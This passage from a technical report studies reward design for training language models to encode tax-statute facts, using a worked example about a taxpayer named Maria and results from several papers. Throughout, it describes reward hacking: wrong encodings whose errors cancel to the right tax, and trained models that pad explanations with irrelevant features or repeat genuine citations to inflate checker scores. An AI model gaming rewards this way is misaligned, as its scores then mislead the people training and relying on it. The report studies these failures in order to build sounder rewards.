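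Writing the relations takes expert time. *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning* (2023) calls extracting them from tax publications tedious and explores having language models translate them into logic. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the collection had grown to 33 relations.

These studies tested tax programs with made-up inputs, not models that read stories. A team could apply the same relations to a model and a program together to test cases that have no gold answers. The relations would have to be precise. A model that records Maria as single and counts Rosa passes the valid test "Losing a dependent child should not lower Maria's tax," because its figure rises from $3,100 to $3,300. The correct increase is $400, half from the lost allowance and half from the smaller standard deduction, so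 a relation that required exactly $400 would catch the error.

Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, describe the same weakness using tax brackets. A single person pays 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next part, so someone with $20,000 owes $2,168. A faulty program that applies 12% to all income returns $2,400, but it still satisfies the relation that people with higher incomes pay more tax.

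Their solution is to compare rates of change across several taxpayers. Their formula limits how far two rates may differ, so a flat tax satisfies it automatically because its rates are all the same. Their "threshold jump" test, which uses two incomes below a bracket boundary and one above it, is more convincing. With incomes of $11,200, $11,600 and $12,000, the tax should rise by $40 and then by $48, but the faulty program gives $48 both times.

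The tests are part of a system in which several language-model agents write and check tax software. With small models such as GPT-4o-mini, the system reached a worst-case pass rate of 45% on complex tasks, against 9% to 15% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 working alone. The result is for the whole system, and the models are now old.

A team could find the boundaries in a large statute with the tool that Goutagny and colleagues built for Catala. It reverses one condition at a time, so many of its test cases come in pairs on opposite sides of a rule. Catala programs have no loops or recursion, which makes this search much easier than in ordinary software.

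The same idea can show whether a reward rejects good encodings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to the checkers used in RLVR. If a transformation is known to preserve correctness, a checker that rejects the transformed answer is wrong, and no person or stronger model has to confirm the error. The paper also counts crashes separately from rejections. For statutes, a team could rename the events in Maria's gold facts, reorder the lines and split her wages into two payments. The reward should stay the same after each change.

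### What these tests miss

A model's mistakes aren't independent, so if it misreads "visits on Sundays" in one version of Maria's story, it will probably misread it in the next. This helps when the change stops the errors from cancelling, because the repeated misreading then produces a wrong answer. But it also means that testing ten versions with different wages is little better than testing one. A change can also remove whatever triggered the error, as when Maria stops being a head of household. A correct answer on the new story is then little evidence about the old encoding.

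Changes to the case can also produce stories that make no sense. Some of the tables that Pasupat and Liang generated had people dying before they were born. Their filter threw out the correct programs for 9% of the questions because of inconsistent data, annotation errors and different readings of the question. If a script removes Ana from Maria's story but leaves a sentence about school fees, a careful reader may conclude that there is still a child. Changes to the law leave the story alone, so they are safer when the team wants to test facts. However, a bug in the statute program will produce wrong reference answers for the changed law as well.

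The hardest problem appears when the tests become part of training. Suppose the reward requires the right tax under many different allowances per person. An encoding of Maria's case passes all of them if it satisfies two conditions:

```
N = 2
W - D = 35000
```

This test rules out "single, three people", but "single, two people, $38,000" always passes, and $38,000 appears in the story as last year's wages. Training would therefore remove the first wrong encoding but could reinforce the second.

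The experiment by Helff and colleagues can't rule out something similar. They measured shortcuts with the same change of names they used in the reward, so any shortcut that survives new names would not have appeared in the gap. A team that trains on perturbed cases should reserve at least one kind of change for measurement. If the reward uses changes to allowances, for example, the team could hold back changes to the head-of-household deduction. Raising that deduction to $5,500 lowers Maria's correct tax to $3,050, while the encoding "single, two people, $38,000" still gives $3,100.

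## Rewarding correct facts as well as correct answers

A reward based on altered laws still scores Maria's facts only by the taxes they produce. A team that has gold facts for her case can also reward the model for getting the facts right. No published training run on statutes appears to have used such a reward, so the scores for Maria below are illustrative calculations. The measured results come from access policies, mathematics, logic problems and legal questions.

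### Five designs applied to Maria's case

Suppose an encoding has four entries: filing status, household size, wages and the child's age. Let f be the share of entries that match the gold facts, and let a be 1 if the tax is right and 0 if it is wrong.

```
weighted sum:          R = λ*f + (1 - λ)*a
facts must pass:       R = a if f = 1, otherwise 0
intermediate amounts:  R = share of deduction, allowance and tax that are right
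altered laws:          R = share of versions of the law that give the right tax
judge model:           R = a if the judge accepts every entry, otherwise 0
```

In the table, λ is 0.5. The three versions of the law are the original, one with an allowance of $2,500 per person, and one with a head-of-household deduction of $5,500. The judge is a second language model that compares the encoding with the story. It flags each false entry 80% of the time, independently of the others, and never flags a true one, so its column shows average rewards.

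| Encoding | Answer only | Weighted sum | Facts must pass | Amounts | Altered laws | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Child aged six instead of nine | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Single, three people | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Single, two people, $38,000 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Head of household, one person, $38,000 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
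| Single, two people, $40,000 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The encoding in the last row has only one error, but it produces a tax of $3,300. Most of the designs give it a lower reward than they give encodings with two errors that happen to cancel.

The weighted sum is the easiest design to adopt, but it gives collisions the most credit. Suppose a model writes eight encodings: one faithful, three "single, three people" and four like the last row. The average reward is 0.59 and "single, three people" has an advantage of +0.67, so training still makes it more common. If the facts carry 90% of the weight, the reward for "single, three people" falls to 0.55, below the average of 0.67, and training makes it less common.

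With n entries, an encoding with one error and the wrong tax earns more than a collision with two errors only if

```
λ > n / (n + 1)
```

That threshold is 80% for four entries and 95% for twenty, so an even split between facts and answers falls well short.

Requiring all the facts to pass excludes every wrong encoding, but it can leave a weak model with nothing to learn from. If a model gets each of twenty entries right 90% of the time, independently, 12% of its encodings are entirely right, and 35% of groups of eight encodings contain no entirely right one. At 80% per entry, 91% of groups contain none.

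*LongRLVR* (2026) offers a compromise from a different task, in which a model selects relevant passages from a long document before answering. Its reward for the selection is

```
R = η*F + (1 - η)*a*F
```

F combines precision and recall, and η is the share of the reward the model gets even when its answer is wrong. Every encoding of Maria's case fills the same four entries, so F equals f. An encoding can't earn more than its fact score, so the three collisions earn at most 0.50. When η is 0.5, the encoding with one error earns 0.38, which is still less than the collisions earn. It earns more than they do when η is above two thirds.

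Credit for intermediate amounts and credit for altered laws work much better if every amount has to be right. Then only the faithful encoding and the one with the wrong age receive any credit. Helff and colleagues found that scoring outputs on renamed puzzles during training prevented the shortcut that renaming exposes, so this kind of reward has some experimental support. If the model also writes the rules, the amounts checked should include the number of people, to catch the doubled allowance.

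The judge's column depends on the judge's mistakes being independent of the model's. If both misread "visits on Sundays" as living with Maria, the judge will accept the third person every time, and "single, three people" will earn 0.20 on average.

When the model writes only the facts and the program has no bugs, getting every fact right guarantees the right tax. Rewarding the answer then adds nothing to a reward for getting every fact right. If the program has a bug, such as a head-of-household deduction of $3,000, rewarding the answer can do harm. With λ at 0.5, Maria's faithful encoding earns 0.50, while one that adds a third person earns 0.88. A reward for the facts alone would still favor the faithful encoding, and the team would notice the bug from the wrong tax.

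### An experiment with an exact check on reasons

The closest training experiment is the one on access policies in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026). Each policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. Arunkumar and colleagues gave the policy, a request and the decision to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, which had to explain the decision in two to four sentences.

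Because the policies are small, a program can try every possible request and find each *minimal sufficient reason*. This is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer settle it without any one of its members. The exact score of an explanation combines two quantities:

```
precision = share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason
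recall    = largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the text cites
score     = 2 * precision * recall / (precision + recall)
```

The score also includes penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision.

The researchers then built simpler checkers like those teams use in practice. The outcome-only checker tests only whether the decision is right. The sufficiency checker rewards an explanation according to how far its cited features settle the decision. The recall-only checker drops precision from the exact formula. Others misread citations at random, use a policy with one rule missing, or use a language model to identify which features the text cites.

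Before training, they measured each checker's *selection error*, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The outcome-only checker did no better than chance, with a selection error of 0.504. The error was 0.208 for sufficiency and 0.132 for recall alone.

The same measure can be applied to the six encodings in Maria's table if we define an encoding's quality as its share of correct entries. The answer-only reward has a selection error of 59%, worse than a coin flip, because it rewards three encodings with two errors each but not the one whose only error is the status. The weighted sum has a selection error of 27% when facts get half the weight and zero when they get 90%.

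All runs started from the same model, already trained on example explanations. Each run lasted 150 steps, with eight explanations per request. The exact check scored every output, regardless of the reward the model received. The final test used 96 requests under four policies the model had never seen. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Training reward | Exact score on unseen policies | Steps without a signal, of 150 |
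|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.731 | |
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 26 |
| Policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | 16 and 4 |
| Outcome only | 0.714 | 137 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667 and 0.639 | 68 and 51 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 | 0 |

The exact reward raised the score to an average of 0.871. The model learned almost nothing from the outcome-only reward, because in 137 steps all eight explanations earned the same reward and every advantage was zero. The small drop to 0.714 is within measurement error.

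This part of the result depends on the setup, because the prompt already stated the decision and the model only had to repeat it. A model that calculates tax will get many answers wrong at first, so rewarding only the outcome should provide a training signal for longer.

The sufficiency reward did more harm. The sufficiency score on the unseen policies reached 0.940, while the exact score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features, from 6.0 to 7.5 per explanation in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In one explanation, five of the eight cited features were irrelevant to the decision, but the sufficiency checker gave it full marks because the eight together determined the decision. Its exact score was 0.55. The explanations had become slightly shorter in words, so a length limit would not have caught this.

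### What replicated, and what carries over to facts

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training software and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. Training on sufficiency gave a lower exact score than training on the exact reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. It also gave a higher number of cited features each time. They repeated the recall-only run once, and the loss was 0.122, compared with 0.083 for sufficiency in the matching setup.

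The size of the damage did not replicate. The damage from sufficiency was 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the repeats. The researchers tested several possible causes, including numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, and none accounted for the gap. They had also fitted a formula that predicts damage from the selection error and the share of steps with a signal. Its constants were much smaller in the repeats, though checkers that overrate explanations still did more damage than those that underrate them.

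Training on nine real public policies and testing on five others showed no clear damage from any checker. The task was too easy. The untrained model already scored 0.759, and even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps.

The lesson from policies, extended by inference to statutes, is to reward fact encodings for precision as well as recall. Suppose a model writes all seven gold lines from the earlier example and adds a false line saying that Rosa lives with Maria. Recall is 100% and precision is 88%, so a reward based only on recall gives the model full credit despite the false household member.

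Padding is probably less dangerous in a tax run that also checks the answer. Citing an extra feature never changed a policy's decision, but adding Rosa lowers Maria's tax to $2,900. An answer check misses only padding that doesn't change this year's tax, such as a false age or a combination of errors that cancel out.

A score that combines precision and recall can still reward padding. When the researchers tested their trained models on five of the real policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest combined score, 0.779, with a recall of 0.965 but a precision of only 0.702. A team should therefore report precision and recall separately.

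### Mixing rewards for steps and answers

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared five weightings in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, using the same weighted sum as above. The process part was the share of calculation steps that matched the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

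| Weight on steps | Right answers (1,319 problems) | Valid reasoning (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 57.4% | |
| 10% | 49.3% | |
| 0% | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy, ten points above rewarding only the answer. That supports rewarding intermediate content even when a team cares mainly about the result. But the model trained this way had the least valid reasoning. Its solutions were long, with contradictions and repeated steps, although the paper's abstract says its step validity was higher. The model trained with a 10% weight on the answer had much better reasoning, and its accuracy was less than three points lower.

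Each row is a single run, and 22% of 45 problems is only ten, so the ordering could change with another seed and the dip at 10% may be noise. A fixed list of entries leaves less room for rambling than a written solution, so the accuracy result is more relevant to fact encodings than the validity result is.

### Crediting each part of the output

A single reward for the whole encoding has another weakness. "Single, three people, $40,000" has the right wages, but the update treats all of its lines alike. *VeriLogic* applies its separate rewards to separate parts of the output. For each logic problem, the model argues in turn that a statement is true, that it is false and that the premises don't settle it, then gives a final answer. The first two arguments include a proof for the checker Lean. The rewards, leaving out their weights, are

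```
whole response:  answer is right + format is valid
each argument:   its verdict is right + its proof passes
                 + verdict, proof and final answer agree
```

The argument that the premises don't settle the question has no proof to check. Training normalizes each argument's reward against the same argument in the other responses, then adds the result only to that argument's words.

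| Training of Qwen3-8B on translated problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 90.00% |
| Random rewards | 91.94% |
| Answer and format | 92.70% |
| Same, plus a reward for each argument | 93.67% |
| Argument rewards spread over the whole response | 90.76% |
| Rewards for "true" and "false" arguments swapped | 72.75% |

The gain from separate rewards is about one point on 1,700 problems, which could be chance. Rewarding answers beat random rewards by even less. The harm from misdirected credit is clearer, since spreading the argument rewards over the whole response did worse than leaving them out. The complete system reached 96.53%, but it also repaired failed proofs at test time.

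AI tools translated the benchmark's problems into Lean, and a true-or-false problem stayed in the data only if its translation allowed a proof of the expected answer. This filter would also have kept any mistranslation that happened to support that answer, a weakness close to this report's subject of wrong facts behind right answers.

The same method could give each of Maria's entries its own advantage. In the group of eight encodings above, the status is right in one and the household size in five. For "single, three people", the status line would get -0.38 and the household line -1.29. However, the encoding also gets an advantage of +1 for its right answer. If the two advantages are added with equal weight, the status line ends at +0.62, and training still reinforces the wrong word "single". Credit for each line therefore works best without the answer reward.

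### Rewards used to train legal models

Legal training runs have mostly added small rewards for form or reasoning to a large reward for the answer. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese legal multiple-choice questions with

```
R = 0.9*answer + 0.1*format + 0.1*judge
```

A language model scores the reasoning 0, 1 or 2 for legal validity and consistency with the reference answer. A well-formatted response with the right answer earns 1.0 out of a possible 1.2 even if its reasoning scores 0. A well-formatted response with the wrong answer earns 0.3 if its reasoning scores 2.

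Once the answers are usually right, the judge affects training more than its weight in the reward would suggest. If all eight answers in a group are right, and the judge gives four of them a 2 and four a 0, GRPO divides by the small spread in rewards and gives advantages of +1 and -1. The update then depends entirely on the judge's scores, including any that are wrong.

Average accuracy on three legal benchmarks rose from 46.6% to 48.0% after supervised training and to 50.4% after reinforcement learning. Having other models review and revise the answers raised it to 53.2%. Cai and colleagues report that adding the judge made training faster and more accurate, but they show this only as a curve on their own benchmark. They didn't evaluate the reasoning step by step, so it's unclear whether the judge made the reasoning more faithful.

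Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, started from the problem that extra rewards can conflict or stop helping. They keep the main reward for the task throughout and add six auxiliary rewards one at a time:

```
R = main reward + the auxiliary reward that is currently active
```

The auxiliary rewards cover such things as output format, style, whether the cited statutes exist and whether they support the conclusion. When an auxiliary reward stops improving results on a development set, training returns to the best saved model and switches to the next one.

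On a benchmark of Chinese court cases, Qwen3-8B scored 0.7667 after supervised training. Reinforcement learning with the main reward alone raised this to 0.7684, adding all six auxiliary rewards at once gave 0.7671, and the schedule gave 0.7786. On SARA's tax amounts, the model's error fell from 8.093 before training to 3.949 after supervised training and 1.753 at the end. This error measures only final amounts, so it doesn't show whether the model understood the taxpayers' circumstances any better.

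The most useful result for fact rewards is a failure the researchers produced on purpose. They kept one auxiliary reward on throughout, for the share of statute citations that are genuine.

| Model | Reward for genuine citations | Score for applying statutes | Citations per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 |
| Citation reward always on | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 |
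| Citation reward scheduled | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 |

This reward measured only precision, so the model raised its score by repeating genuine statutes until the false ones were a small share of the total. The policy model had similarly raised its recall score by adding irrelevant items. If six of seven lines about Maria are right, repeating a correct one nine more times raises precision from 86% to 94%. A fact reward should therefore remove duplicates before scoring.

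Other legal rewards have similar gaps. *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) trains models to calculate compensation and adds a reward for covering legal keywords, which for traffic accidents are liability, insurance and compensation calculation. A response that uses those terms can earn this reward even if it assigns liability to the wrong driver. *LegalOne* (2026) moves from objective metrics on easy tasks to rubric-based grading on hard ones, so its later stages depend on the grader.

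### Cost, valid alternatives and unreliable judges

*Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* avoids annotated reasoning because it is expensive and error-prone, and so are gold facts. Writing them for 1,000 short cases would take 167 hours at ten minutes per case. Many teams could manage that, but 100,000 cases would be too much work.

Starting with the facts takes less work. A script can invent a family and its income, the statute program can compute the tax, and a language model can write the story. Someone still has to check that the stories state every fact correctly, and invented stories will probably be plainer than real case files. A team can also save work by annotating only some cases. In the digit experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them.

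Rewarding correct facts is harder when a case has several faithful encodings. Suppose 700 of 1,000 encodings are faithful, but the matching program rejects 5% of those because they record the facts in an unusual form. Suppose also that 5% of the 300 wrong encodings are collisions, which produce the right tax from wrong facts. Fifty encodings then have the right tax but fail the match, and giving them all zero would penalize 35 faithful encodings along with 15 wrong ones.

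Some of that penalty is harmless, since it teaches the model to follow the conventions of the gold facts. The penalty does harm when the model rarely uses those conventions, because its faithful encodings then get no reward. The weighted sum doesn't solve this problem, because it gives partial credit to both faithful alternatives and collisions.

It is better to treat the fifty separately:

```
facts match the gold facts:             R = 1
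facts don't match and the tax is wrong: R = 0
facts don't match and the tax is right: run both sets of facts under altered laws;

R = 1 only if they agree every time
```

An encoding that splits Maria's wages into two payments passes this test, but all three of her collisions fail. The altered laws need gold facts too, because the program computes the reference answers from them. A judge or a person can check the few encodings that pass for errors such as a wrong age.

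Without gold facts, a team must rely on a judge, and a judge can reward fluent mistakes. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a solution that wrongly assumed four variables were equal. A learned scorer still gave its steps 0.736 out of 1. The paper's method subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions to the same problem, 0.643, so wrong solutions get no bonus on average. The model trained with this method solved 74.9% of one set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.7% with outcome-only training.

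That correction wouldn't stop collisions because it applies only to wrong answers. "Single, three people" would keep its full advantage for the right tax and gain whatever the judge added. For facts, the judge should be able to withhold the reward for the answer. Consistent with this, *Veri-R1* (2025), which trains models to check claims against evidence, adds a weight meant to discourage shortcuts that merely reach the right verdict. Models trained with that weight did better than models that had only the extra reward for finding evidence.

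The judge in the policy experiment did no measurable harm, though there was only one run. It only listed the features an explanation cited, and the exact formula calculated the score. Its selection error before training was 0.090. A judge for Maria's facts could have a similarly narrow job, deciding for each entry whether the words the model cites support it.

### What to adopt first

The order below follows from these results and the arithmetic on Maria's case. Each row adds to the one above it.

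| Budget | What to do | What still earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A few days of programming | Require exact amounts, avoid yes/no questions, and measure the reward's selection error on hand-made encodings | Every collision |
| A judge model | Pay for the right answer only if the judge accepts every entry | Collisions that the judge misreads |
| Gold facts for a few hundred cases | Use the three-way rule on these cases and the judge on the rest | The judge's mistakes on the rest |
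| Gold facts for every case | Use the three-way rule throughout, with credit for each line while the model is weak | Errors in the gold facts, and encodings that agree under every law tested |

The hand-made encodings should include faithful ones in unusual forms, ones with extra or missing facts, and known collisions. Measuring selection error on them requires no training, so a team should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the reward or the judge.

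A team that has only a few hundred sets of gold facts should use most of them for the kinds of cases where the counting procedure found systematic collisions, such as heads of household. It should keep some out of training to test the judge and the finished model. Even with gold facts for every case, checking the answer is useful, because an encoding that matches the gold facts but gives the wrong tax points to a mistake in the program or in the gold data.
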